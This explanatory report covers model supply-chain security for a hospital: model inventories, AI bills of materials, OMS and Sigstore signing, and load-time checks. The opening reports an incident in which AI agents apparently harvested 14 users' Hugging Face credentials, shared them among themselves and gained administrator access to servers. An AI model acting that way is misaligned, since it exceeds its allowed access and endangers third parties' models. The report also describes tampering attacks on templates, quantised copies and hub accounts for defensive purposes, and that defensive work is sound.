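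The agents probably could have altered some Hugging Face users' models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found the credentials of 14 users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the hub, and shared the credentials with other agents.

OpenAI also reports that agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a server cluster. This alone doesn't show that they could write to the storage that holds the models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline, adds that the agents obtained write permissions but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

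If an agent had used one of the 14 credentials to replace the weights of a popular model, a hospital that had pinned the previous month's version would have been safe, but one that first downloaded the model that weekend would have approved the tampered file.

The publisher's signature would have protected this second hospital if the publisher had kept the signing key separate from the stolen account. Signing adds the most protection when a model is downloaded for the first time.

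### Which control would have stopped which attack

A good inventory includes digests, but the table treats the two separately, so its first column of answers applies to entries that contain a name and an approval but no digest. A "yes" also holds only if the check runs on the machine in question.

| Attack | Inventory that machines enforce | Digest recorded before the attack | Signature from a trusted signer |
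|---|---|---|---|
| A user runs a script by hand from the fake Privacy Filter repository | No, because no model loader is involved | No | No, unless the user checks before running anything |
| A fake Llama model runs code when it loads | Yes, because nobody approved it | No earlier digest exists | Yes |
| An attacker registers an abandoned account name | No, because the name is approved | Yes | Yes, if the check expects the original publisher's key |
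| The owner rewrites the template of an approved GGUF model | No | Yes | Only if the hospital signed the tested file itself and accepts no other signer |
| The hospital approves a GGUF file that already contains a hidden program | No | No | No, if the hospital trusts the uploader |
| The owner changes a repository between Diffusers' check and its download | No, but a record of library versions shows which machines to update | Yes, if the user pins the exact commit | Only if the hospital verifies the complete download before any of its code runs |
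| Diffusers overlooks a code file with an unusual name | No, but a record of library versions shows which machines to update | No, if the file was there from the start | No, if a trusted publisher signed it |
| An attacker changes a hosted model with stolen credentials (possible in July 2026, with no evidence that it happened) | No | Yes, for hospitals that already had a good copy | Yes, for new users too, if the signing key is safe |

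## What should an inventory record, and how complete are existing ones?

A model inventory and an AI bill of materials both list models with their names and versions. A bill of materials describes one model or system, usually comes from whoever built it, and is the same for every customer, while the inventory covers everything the hospital holds or runs. Only the hospital can write the inventory, because no supplier can tell where the hospital has put a file or whether anyone there has approved it.

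### How a bill feeds the inventory

Suppose the data team produces a bill of materials for the letter-writing assistant, listing the base model, tokenizer, chat template, adapter and serving container. A program looks up each component's digest in the inventory. If it finds a match, it adds the assistant to the list of systems that use that file. If it doesn't, it creates a record with the status "not approved" and alerts a staff member, who adds what the bill can't supply, such as the owner and the permitted use.

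The program matches digests rather than names, which the attacks through model hubs showed to be unreliable. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner agencies, describes a similar step, in which an organisation compares its SBOMs with its own list of approved and unapproved software.

This process would have missed the laptop copy. The copy isn't part of the server system, so it isn't in the assistant's bill of materials, and the copy's maker didn't supply one. Someone at the hospital has to find the file and write the record.

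### What the G7 and CISA ask for

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It is voluntary and contains 50 elements in seven clusters:

- Metadata (10 elements) describes the bill itself, including its author, date and signature and the tool that produced it.
- System level properties (9) covers the whole application, including its components, how data flows between them and its intended use.
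- Models (13) covers each model's name, version, producer, digest, licence, training and limitations.
- Datasets (10) covers where the data came from and how sensitive it is. The hospital's entry would show that the adapter learned from patients' letters.
- Infrastructure (2) lists the software needed to run the system and links to a list of hardware.
- Security properties (4) covers protective measures, certifications and known flaws.
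- Key performance indicators (2) covers security test results and operational figures such as uptime.

The CISA guide applies to all software and has 17 data fields. The G7 elements supplement general fields like these. Six pieces of information matter most for detecting a tampered file or tracing where it went.

| Information | G7 elements for AI | CISA's general elements |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Yes, with the algorithm | Yes, with the algorithm (new since the 2021 edition) |
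| Version | Yes | Yes |
| Producer | Yes, and may name several | Yes, but only one |
| Parent model | Yes, in the model's description and as a "derived from" relationship | No, because the relationship field covers only components needed for operation |
| Location inside the organisation | No | No |
| Signature | Only on the bill | Only on the bill |

In both documents, the signature comes from the bill's author, who may not have made the model. The signature can still protect the model indirectly, as a signed manifest does, if the bill contains the model's correct digest and someone checks the model file against it. CISA treats a bill's accuracy and completeness as a separate problem, which a signature doesn't solve.

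The G7 document includes a "model hash value" element and gives the weights, the model file or other related artefacts as examples of what to hash. It has no separate element for templates or adapters. A bill of materials could therefore fill the hash element with the digest of the weights alone, and an attacker could then edit a separate chat template without causing a mismatch.

CISA's general rules leave out even more. CISA asks for every component, including the components of components, but lets authors omit files that aren't code. A safetensors weights file contains no code, so an author could read the rule as permission to omit it, although the guide counts AI systems as components. Anyone requesting a bill of materials from a supplier should therefore ask explicitly for the digest of every file the model loads.

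Both documents will probably change. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects revisions as the technology develops.

### CycloneDX or SPDX?

Programs can read a bill of materials only if it follows a known format. Two such formats are CycloneDX, which began at OWASP and is now an Ecma standard, and SPDX, which comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the two have comparable core capabilities, and organisations usually choose between them based on their own priorities.

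SPDX and CycloneDX differ more in their support for AI. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared both formats against 41 security fields for LLMs. SPDX 3.0 covered many of the fields on identity and evaluation, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered little more than basic identity. Neither had proper fields for quantisation, adapters or tokenizer integrity, all of which matter for the laptop copy.

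This comparison may be too harsh on CycloneDX. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to hold model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models), training settings and the origin of data. Ecma also published a newer edition of CycloneDX in December 2025, two months after the comparison. Users can also extend the format. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields for a model's digest, its quantisation and the digest of its container.

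The hospital should accept both formats, as CISA recommends, because its suppliers will use both.

### A full record for the laptop copy

The hospital's record could look like this if someone had entered the quantised copy in January. All names, dates and digests are invented, and a real record would give the digests in full.

| Field | Entry | Could a bill supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | corvid-8b-q4.gguf, one file with weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings | Yes |
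| Version | Commit 4e9a2f7, downloaded 9 January 2026 | Yes, except the download date |
| Digest | SHA-256, begins 7b1e90c4 | Yes |
| Producer | Hub account "quantworks", unconnected with the base developer | Yes |
| Parent model | Corvid-8B, commit 81c03d5, weights digest begins d20f6a18 (the producer's claim, unverified) | Yes, as a claim |
| Change from parent | Rounded from 16 to 4 bits per weight, exact method unknown | Yes |
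| Signature | None from the producer; the hospital signed the file on 12 January | Only a producer's signature |
| Software needed | GGUF reader, version 3.2 or later | Yes |
| Locations | 23 ward laptops, by asset number; master copy in the IT software store | No |
| Owner | Head of clinical applications | No |
| Approver | Clinical safety officer, 12 January 2026 | No |
| Permitted use | First drafts of discharge letters, each checked by a doctor | No |
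| Tests | Clinicians tested this exact file on 200 old letters | No |
| Withdrawal date | 14 April 2026, when the hospital stopped using 4-bit models for letters | No |

The hospital could take most of the upper half of the record from a bill of materials, but it has to write the lower half itself. With this record, it could have caught the tampered file in March, found all 23 laptops in April and searched for the GGUF reader in May.

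The record can't prove that the copy came from the stated parent. If this matters, the hospital can download the base model and quantise it itself. This removes the third party and takes little computing power compared with training.

The clinical safety officer approved this file only for letters, so a doctor who uses it to suggest doses is running an unapproved model even though the digest matches. The withdrawal date should also never be blank. In January the officer could have entered a date one year ahead, so that the approval would lapse unless someone renewed it.

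### What 97,940 generated bills contained

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information a program can collect from public model pages. They started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. For each one, an OWASP tool read the repository, wrote a bill of materials in CycloneDX format and scored it out of 100.

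The tool sorts fields into five categories. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts a percentage if important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| External references, such as links to papers | 10 | 68.02% |
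| Metadata, such as the model's purpose | 20 | 40.00% |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.51% |

These averages add up to about 57 points before penalties. The average final score was 54.31, and no bill scored above 68.7.

The perfect result for required fields means very little, because a tool can fill in all four without any information about the model. The fields are the format's name and version, a serial number, and the version of the bill of materials. Erfan and colleagues also excluded any bill that a program couldn't read.

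Information about the models themselves was much sparser. Only 39.35% of the bills listed a dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% had a safety assessment. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

The tool probably caused some of these gaps. The intended-use field was empty in all 97,940 bills, but model cards are the usual place to explain what a model is for, and it is hard to believe that none of them did. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

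Publishers' documentation habits also affect completeness. Among models with both a research paper and a listed dataset, 49.04% of the bills of materials included limitations, compared with 7.16% for models with neither. The same tool processed both groups, so the tool can't easily explain the whole difference.

None of the fields that the study reports is a digest of the weights or a signature, so a model could get a high score and its bill would still give the hospital no way to detect a swapped file. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were GGUF copies of well-known models, the same kind of file as the hospital's laptop copy.

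### Valid documents and missing models

A bill of materials is valid if it follows the rules of its format, even if its entries are false or useless. A program that checks validity will therefore accept placeholder text as a description, or the wrong parent model. CISA asks authors to mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld, which is better than a placeholder because readers can see the gap and ask about it.

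Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed a detailed bill of materials and tried filling it in by hand for the laboratory's internal LLM platform. Many questions required facts that the models' publishers had never released or that nobody could check. The researchers concluded that complete documentation did not guarantee that the security risks were understood, and that completing it by hand would not work at scale. They recommend recording the source of each answer and how much confidence it deserves.

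They then built a scanner that focuses on facts a program can verify. When they changed one byte in a weights file from a 4-bit copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the loader rejected the file because its digest no longer matched. The test was small, but checking the digest revealed a change that a written description of the model could not have.

An inventory can also have complete records and still omit artefacts. Filling in every field for the hospital's 34 recorded artefacts would not add the six it missed. Erfan and colleagues didn't have this problem because Hugging Face gave them a list of every public model, but nobody can give the hospital such a list. Their results also don't cover the private registries where organisations keep their own models, so they can't show how complete those registries are.

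If the hospital has time for only one improvement, it should probably create short records for the missing six before perfecting the other 34. A digest, location, owner and approval status are enough to start with.

### How to find models that nobody recorded

The obvious method is a storage scan, in which a program searches disks and shared folders for typical model files, such as those ending in .gguf or .safetensors, computes their digests and compares them with the inventory. It would find the laptop copy and the doctor's favourite chatbot model. It would miss models on laptops that are switched off, models inside container images (unless it opens them) and, if it looks only at file names, renamed files.

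Siddiq and colleagues tested four tools that scan models for malicious content and found that they mainly examine the model files, not the configuration or the rest of the repository's code. An inventory scan with the same focus would record the weights but miss any Python file that runs when they load.

Download logs show which machines contacted a model hub, sometimes before anyone has run the model. But web traffic is encrypted, so unless the hospital's network decrypts it, the log may show only that a laptop contacted Hugging Face, not which model it downloaded. Logs also omit files that arrived on a USB stick, files downloaded before logging began, and adapters that the data team trained itself.

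The hospital can also search its code. Programs often name the model they load, so a search can reveal one that no machine has downloaded yet. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examines whether open-source projects declare their models in one central place or scatter the references through the code. Scattered references are harder to find, and a search will miss a name that the program assembles while running. It will also miss a doctor's use of a ready-made chat application.

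Runtime checks record what a machine loads. Radanliev and colleagues built a monitor that watches a running program and records the checksum of each model file the program loads. They tested it in a simulated health research environment with a cancer prediction model, not an LLM, so it is unclear how well it would work on a busy LLM server. Such a monitor can detect a model that arrived seconds earlier, but not one that sits unused on a disk. It also can't detect models on machines where nobody installed it, which would probably include the data scientist's test server.

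The hospital could look for that server by probing its network for the default ports of model servers. This would help, but the internet scans described earlier found only about a fifth of public Ollama services on the default port.

When an organisation trains its own model, it is easiest to create the record during training. AIGen, a tool by Pepe and colleagues, collects settings and results from MLflow, a common program for logging training runs, and writes them into an SPDX bill. An LLM drafts the descriptive fields from the project's code and documentation. In a test on eight open-source projects, the researchers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and another 32% as good. But the LLM sometimes made things up, and an invented limitation is worse than an empty field because nobody will see that information is missing. AIGen could have recorded the hospital's adapter on the day it was trained,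 but not the laptop copy, which came from outside.

Because each method misses different things, the hospital should use at least two. The overlap between them also gives a rough estimate of how many models remain unfound. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. If one method finds *a* models, another finds *b*, and *m* models appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

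Suppose a storage scan finds 30 of the hospital's artefacts, the download logs show 24, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. The two methods together found 34, so about two seem to be missing. In this example, six are actually missing. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the methods miss models independently, but both would miss a file that a doctor brought in on a USB stick and keeps on a laptop that is usually switched off. The estimate is therefore better as a warning that models are missing than as proof that none are.

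### Do inventories go stale, and do they help attackers?

The common objection that an inventory is out of date as soon as someone finishes it is truer of some fields than others. If the hospital updates a model and forgets to record the new digest, a program that checks digests will reject the new file, and staff will quickly notice. No such check catches an entry that becomes wrong because an owner leaves or a laptop moves to another ward, so the hospital needs to repeat its scans and give every approval an end date.

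Bills also go out of date. CISA asks for a new bill with every new software version and a corrected one when the author finds a mistake. It admits that cloud services change so often that this could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests that customers could fetch a current snapshot automatically. A hospital that gets its LLM through a cloud service may have to accept a record that is always slightly out of date. The hospital controls when files on its own machines change, so it can create the new record as part of each update.

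The other objection is that a list of models, versions and locations would help an attacker. The hospital's inventory would, since it would show which laptops still run a GGUF reader with a known flaw. But an inventory doesn't have to be public. CISA accepts access controls on bills of materials as long as they don't keep the information from authorised people or trusted security tools. The hospital should avoid restricting access too tightly, because a security team that has to wait two days for access can't respond quickly to a new flaw.

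Publishing a bill of materials for an open-weight model is much less risky, because an attacker can already download and examine the model. Digests are safe to publish, since they don't help anyone make a matching file.

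## How is a model signed and verified?

Neither a digest nor a manifest of digests shows who created it. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a system that checks model files against a manifest before running them, therefore treats signing the manifest as a separate requirement.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) combines the two. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a standard for models of any type and size. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model's files.

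### What goes into the signature file

Suppose the hospital's data team has finished the adapter for discharge letters and wants to sign it before handing it to the IT department. The folder contains three small files. The digests are invented and shortened.

| File | Contents | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_config.json | Settings | 5c0e91d7 |
| adapter_model.safetensors | The adapter's weights | a91f3b42 |
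| chat_template.jinja | The script that formats each conversation | 3b77c8e0 |

The signing program first computes the digest of each file. It can split a very large weights file into pieces and hash several at once. It then lists every file's path and digest in the manifest. Because each entry includes the path, swapping the names of two files would count as a change.

Next, the program puts the manifest into one fixed form, because the same list could be written with different spacing or in a different order, and a signature on one version wouldn't be valid for the others. The program can then also compute a single root digest for the whole list. CoSAI suggests this so that other documents can refer to the model by one value, which the hospital could record in its inventory.

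The program then places the manifest in a *statement*, a standard form for claims about software, and signs the statement. The statement and signature go in an envelope, and the envelope goes in a bundle with whatever else a verifier needs, such as a certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains these layers. The bundle is saved as one text file, called model.sig by default, which the data team can store beside the adapter. Anyone can decode this file with ordinary tools and see the list of digests.

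If the data team had signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed parts from different versions of the adapter, such as January's weights and March's template. Each signature would pass, although nobody had tested that combination. The team could also have packed everything into one large file and signed that, as publishers of operating systems do, but Red Hat objects that users would then have to download and verify the whole package even if they needed only part of it. With a manifest, a user who loads only the safetensors version of a model can verify those files and skip the pickle version in the same repository.

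### The verifier's steps

When the IT department receives the adapter, its verification program should do the following:

1. Open the signature file. If there isn't one, stop.
2. Check that the signer is one the IT department expects. The department has to supply the expected key or identity itself.
3. Check the signature on the statement. This fails if anyone has altered the manifest since the data team signed it.
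4. Extract the manifest from the statement.
5. Compute the digest of every file in the folder.
6. Compare these digests with the manifest.

Checking the signature before the files saves time, because the program can reject a forged manifest without hashing gigabytes of weights. Hashing the data as it arrives can add little delay. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that it added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140-gigabyte artefact.

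If *H* is the hash function, the comparison in step 6 passes only if

{(path, *H*(file)) for every file in the folder} = {(path, digest) for every entry in the manifest}

The two sets must be equal, so an altered, missing or extra file makes the check fail. The table shows how this works for the adapter.

| What someone does | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three files with matching digests | Pass |
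| Adds a hidden instruction to the chat template | A digest beginning e2d40f19 instead of 3b77c8e0 | Fail |
| Deletes adapter_config.json | An entry with no file | Fail |
| Adds a file called extra_weights.bin | A file with no entry | Fail |
| Edits the template and updates the manifest to match | A signature that doesn't fit the statement | Fail |
| Edits the template and signs everything with another key | A valid signature from an unexpected signer | Fail |
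| Restores last year's adapter with its original signature | Matching files and the expected signer | Pass |

The last row passes because the data team did sign last year's adapter. Kliukovkin warns that a check of only the signer's identity accepts anything that signer has ever signed. The hospital needs its inventory to show which version it currently approves.

Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models, deleted its config.json and got a verification error. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a verifier that rejects missing, added and modified files. It accepted the original copy of a large model and rejected a copy with six altered blocks of weights. These were small demonstrations, but the results follow from how digests work, so there is little reason to expect different ones on other models.

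Added files are the easiest to miss. A badly written verifier might confirm that every file listed in the manifest is intact and report success without checking for extra files. Some software selects files to load by name, so an extra file can change what the system loads even if every original file is intact.

A check can fail even when there has been no attack. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its signed Granite models, includes a step to make sure Git's large-file tool has fetched the weights before the signature is checked. Until then, the folder contains small placeholder files with different digests. Staff who see a few such false alarms may start to ignore real ones, so it helps if the error message identifies the file that doesn't match.

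### Files that the manifest leaves out

The signature file can't be listed in its own manifest, because adding its digest would change the file and therefore the digest. The signing library also ignores Git's own files by default, which is usually harmless because they record the repository's history and aren't part of the model.

Suppose, however, that the data team edits the chat template every week and leaves it out of the manifest to avoid re-signing the adapter each time. The manifest then has two entries, and the IT department configures its verifier to ignore chat_template.jinja. Anyone who can write to the folder can now change the template, and the adapter will still pass verification.

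*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changed templates and metadata. Signing only the weights or the container didn't stop it, because the signature didn't cover the parts that were changed. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but, according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely sign everything.

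The person who runs the verifier can also create this gap by telling it which paths to ignore. IBM's command excludes only two Git paths, but a command copied from a less carefully written help page could exclude the template, and the program would still report success. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which files staff may exclude, and record any exclusions in the inventory beside the signature.

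### A key, a certificate or a login

Step 3 shows only that the signer had a particular private key. The hospital still has to link that key to a person or organisation, and OMS supports several ways to do this.

The simplest method is a *bare key*. The data team creates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the IT department. This works well between two teams in the same building and needs no outside service. But the key doesn't include its owner's name or an expiry date, so somebody has to record these separately. If the key comes from an outside developer, the hospital must also trust the website or email that delivered it. The signature file may contain a copy of the public key, but checking the signature against that copy wouldn't reveal tampering, because an attacker who signed a tampered model would include their own public key.

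A *certificate* is a signed document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named organisation. If the hospital trusts the authority to check names properly, it can check keys from many publishers without collecting each one separately. An organisation can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else vouches for the name. Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

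With either method, the signer usually has to protect a private key for a long time. Google (2025) argues that the average developer wouldn't want to manage keys or replace them after a compromise. *Sigstore*, a collection of tools and public services for signing software, removes this burden by using each key only briefly.

Suppose a data scientist signs the adapter with Sigstore. The signing program creates a new key pair, and the data scientist logs in with an account from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider issues a token that confirms who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The program then signs the manifest. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. People call this "keyless" signing, although a key exists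 briefly.

An automated process can sign in the same way. If the data team trains adapters through GitHub Actions, the signer identity can be the workflow file and branch the job ran from. This identity is more useful to the IT department than an employee's email address because it identifies the process that produced the files.

The verifier needs both the expected identity and the login provider that confirmed it. IBM's guide, for example, specifies a Granite email address and IBM's own login service. If the hospital checked only the address, an impostor could pass the check if any other provider that Sigstore accepts wrongly confirmed that the address was theirs.

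| Method | What the hospital needs beforehand | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The signer's public key | Whoever delivered the key, and the signer's care of the private key |
| Certificate | The authority's certificate and the signer's name | The authority's checks, and the signer's care of the private key |
| Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and the security of the signer's account |

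For the hospital's own adapters, a bare key or an internal certificate is probably enough. Both also suit machines without an internet connection, and Kliukovkin proposes them for that purpose. Sigstore is more attractive for outside models, because the hospital doesn't have to obtain and store every publisher's key.

### What the transparency log adds

Sigstore records signatures in a *transparency log*, a public record that accepts new entries but is designed so that nobody can quietly change or delete old ones. Signing certificates are short-lived, so the hospital may verify the adapter months after the data scientist's certificate expired. The log entry gives the hospital the evidence it needs that the data scientist signed while the certificate was still valid.

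The hospital can check an entry without downloading the whole log. The log's software arranges the entries in a tree by hashing neighbouring entries together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest at the top represents the entire log. To prove that an entry is present, the log's software supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the top, and the verifier recomputes the top digest. A log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* digests for this, or roughly 30 for a billion entries. The signing library checks the proof automatically.

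The log also makes some misuse visible. Someone who steals a bare key can sign models in secret, and the key's owner may not find out until a victim complains. With Sigstore, verifiers reject a signature that isn't in the log, so an attacker who takes over the data scientist's account has to leave a public entry under that identity. If the data team monitors the log, it will notice a signature that nobody on the team made.

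This monitoring doesn't prevent a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name, although Sigstore's announcement claims it does. An insider with access to the signing identity can still produce a valid signature, which will pass every check until someone notices the log entry and warns users. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to watch for their own identity in the log. The hospital can't easily do this for a publisher because it doesn't know which of the publisher's signatures are legitimate.

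If the data scientist signs the hospital's adapter this way, anyone can look in the public log to see when they signed and which identity their certificate shows. An organisation that doesn't want these details to be public can run its own private copy of Sigstore, but it then has to maintain the certificate authority and the log itself.

### From signed files to signed claims

The three-file example shows that particular bytes came from a particular signer. CoSAI wants publishers to also sign claims about how they made a model and how it performs. Each claim has an identified signer and is one of three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score.

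CoSAI recommends reaching this in three stages, which it calls maturity levels:

- Level 1, basic artefact integrity, is a signature on the files like the one in the example.
- Level 2, signature chaining and lineage, links models that depend on one another. The data team's signed statement would include the digest of the base model it used for the adapter. The base developer's own signature would cover that model, so the hospital could follow the links back to the developer.
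- Level 3 adds structured claims about training, testing and compliance that a program can check. The hospital could refuse to run any letter-writing model without a signed statement that clinicians had tested exactly those files.

The claims in levels 2 and 3 are usually harder to check. The hospital can check an integrity claim by recomputing the digests, but it usually can't repeat the training, so the signature on a provenance claim shows only who made the claim. The laptop copy has the same problem. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest maker can put a valid signature on a backdoored quantised copy.

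CoSAI points out that consumers can trust a signer less after it makes a false claim, which gives a large company a good reason to be truthful. The incentive is weaker for an anonymous account, such as the maker of the laptop copy, because its owner could abandon the account once its reputation is damaged and open another.

The timing of a signature also affects which changes verification can detect. If the data team signs the adapter when training ends, any later change will make verification fail. If the team waits a week, until it hands the adapter over, someone could alter the files in the meantime and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and sees value in another signed claim at publication. The hospital could then compare the digests in the two claims to see whether the files changed in between.

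The available software is still mostly at level 1. OMS has an optional section for extra information, which Maruseac and colleagues described in June 2025 as awaiting future support. The October 2025 documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* also described signed model cards as planned. A hospital that wants level 3 today would have to build part of the system itself, and would still need a rule for suppliers who sign only the files.

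### Signatures from authors and from hubs

Either a model's author or the hub that distributes it can sign it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) explains the trade-off for software packages. An author's signature lets users detect changes made after signing, including changes on the hub, but the author has to learn how to sign. A signature from the hub is easier for the author, but users can't detect a harmful change made while the hub is handling the files.

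Google's model hub Kaggle has tried the second approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically. The hub acts as the login provider and confirms which account made the upload. It then obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs the model, and displays a "signed" status on the page. Access controls limit who can sign on behalf of an organisation.

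OpenSSF says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor's account, but they still need to know which account belongs to Meta. If Hugging Face had used this system, the owner of the fake Privacy Filter repository would have received a valid signature for the account Open-OSS. An attacker with a stolen password could also upload a tampered model, and the hub would sign it in the victim's name. Authors can avoid this problem by signing before they upload, with a key or identity that the hub account doesn't control.

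NVIDIA's approach is between the two. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs models just before publishing them in its NGC Catalog, and users verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate. When NVIDIA trained the model, it is both the author and the hub. But the worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match what Meta released, so the hospital has to trust NVIDIA to have handled them properly.

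The hospital should also be careful with the certificate. NVIDIA instructs users to download it from an NGC web address before verifying the model. An attacker who controlled both downloads could supply a tampered model and a certificate that matched its signature. If the hospital obtains the certificate once, checks it through another channel and keeps its own copy, an attacker who later takes over the servers can't replace that copy.

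CoSAI claims that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this holds only if the author signs the model and the user checks the author's signature. A distributor that is the only signer can alter the model before signing it. It would probably be best for authors to sign during training and for hubs to verify that signature on upload before adding their own. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checks when a model reaches a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when someone uses it to build another model.

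### How common are signed models?

NVIDIA says that it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signed models. In *Security Development Lifecycle for NVIDIA AI Enterprise*, it says only that it has started signing models and aims to cover all of them eventually. That document may be older, or it may include models from other publishers. The NGC catalogue shows whether each model version is signed, so the hospital can check the one it wants.

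IBM signs some of its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it could change in ways that break existing uses. The library *model-signing 1.1.1* was still listed as "alpha" six months after version 1.0 launched. OpenSSF calls the Kaggle work an integration in one place and an experiment in another, so that work is weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle models are signed.

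There seems to be no public count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face for 2026. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues found a low signing rate on the site in 2023, but that rate covered signed commits, not OMS signatures. A signed commit authenticates one change to a repository, and the owner can mix signed and unsigned changes, so it gives much weaker assurance than a signature on the complete set of files.

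Many of the early signatures were also unusable. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2% on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and 68.5% on Maven, which hosts Java packages. A signature can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired key or a public key that the signer never published. On Docker Hub, which distributes container images and has a dedicated signing tool, every signature was sound.

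These figures predate OMS, but they suggest what might make signing more common. Maven requires signatures, and nearly all its packages have them. On PyPI, signing declined after the site began to emphasize it less. News of major attacks had no visible effect on signing at any of the four sites. Maintainers who signed once tended to continue, which suggests that the main obstacle is getting started. The sites also differ in other ways, so Schorlemmer and colleagues can't be certain that rules and tools caused these differences. If model hubs work similarly, automatically signing every upload would increase the number of signatures far more than another warning about malicious models.

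Signatures help a hospital only if it checks them. Kliukovkin finds that publishers have begun to sign models, but that someone still has to check the signature manually when a serving system downloads a model. For example, NVIDIA's model containers automatically compare the checksums of the files they download, but NVIDIA leaves the signature check to the user.

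## Where must the check happen to stop an unapproved model from loading?

The program that loads the model, or something that runs just before it, has to check the signature and stop if the check fails, because a signature doesn't block anything by itself. If the IT department checks the discharge-letter adapter and gets an error, but someone copies the folder to the server anyway, the server will load it because the server never ran the check.

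Signing tools mostly leave this step to the user, and Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* says this is true of Sigstore's own tools. The hospital also has to write the rule itself, since no publisher knows which models the hospital has approved. CoSAI sees an advantage in this, because consumers who set their own rules can react faster when an attacker compromises a supplier.

### The rule that the inventory supplies

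The inventory already holds what the loader needs. A loader should load an artefact for a particular use only if all of these are true:

- The inventory has an entry for this name and version, and the entry approves this use today.
- The digest of the files equals the digest in the entry.
- The signature is valid and comes from the signer in the entry.
- The signed statement gives the same name and version as the entry.

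For a model with several files, the digest in the entry is the root digest of the manifest.

If a file's exact digest is in the inventory, checking its signature at load time adds little. Staff mainly use the signature earlier, when they decide whether to add the entry. Checking it again still protects the hospital if someone tampers with the inventory, because the attacker would also need a signing key. The signature matters more if the hospital doesn't record every digest. For example, the data team might retrain the adapter each week, and the hospital might approve any release from version 14 onwards that the team's training process has signed.

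Suppose the hospital now uses version 14 of the adapter and has withdrawn version 9 because that version sometimes left allergy warnings out of letters. The table compares a loader that checks only for a trusted signer with one that applies the whole rule.

| What someone tries to load | Checks only the signer | Applies the whole rule | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 14, approved and intact | Loads | Loads | Nothing |
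| A chatbot model from a trusted publisher, validly signed, which nobody approved | Loads | Refuses, because there is no entry | Approve it or remove it |
| Version 14 with the wrong digest | Refuses if an outsider changed the files, but loads if the data team signed new files under the old number | Refuses | Keep the files as evidence and restore a good copy |
| Version 9, withdrawn, with its original signature | Loads | Refuses, because its approval has ended | Find out how it came back |
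| Version 14 with no signature file | Refuses | Refuses | Restore the signature and find out who removed it |

The hospital's objection to the chatbot model and version 9 exists only in its inventory.

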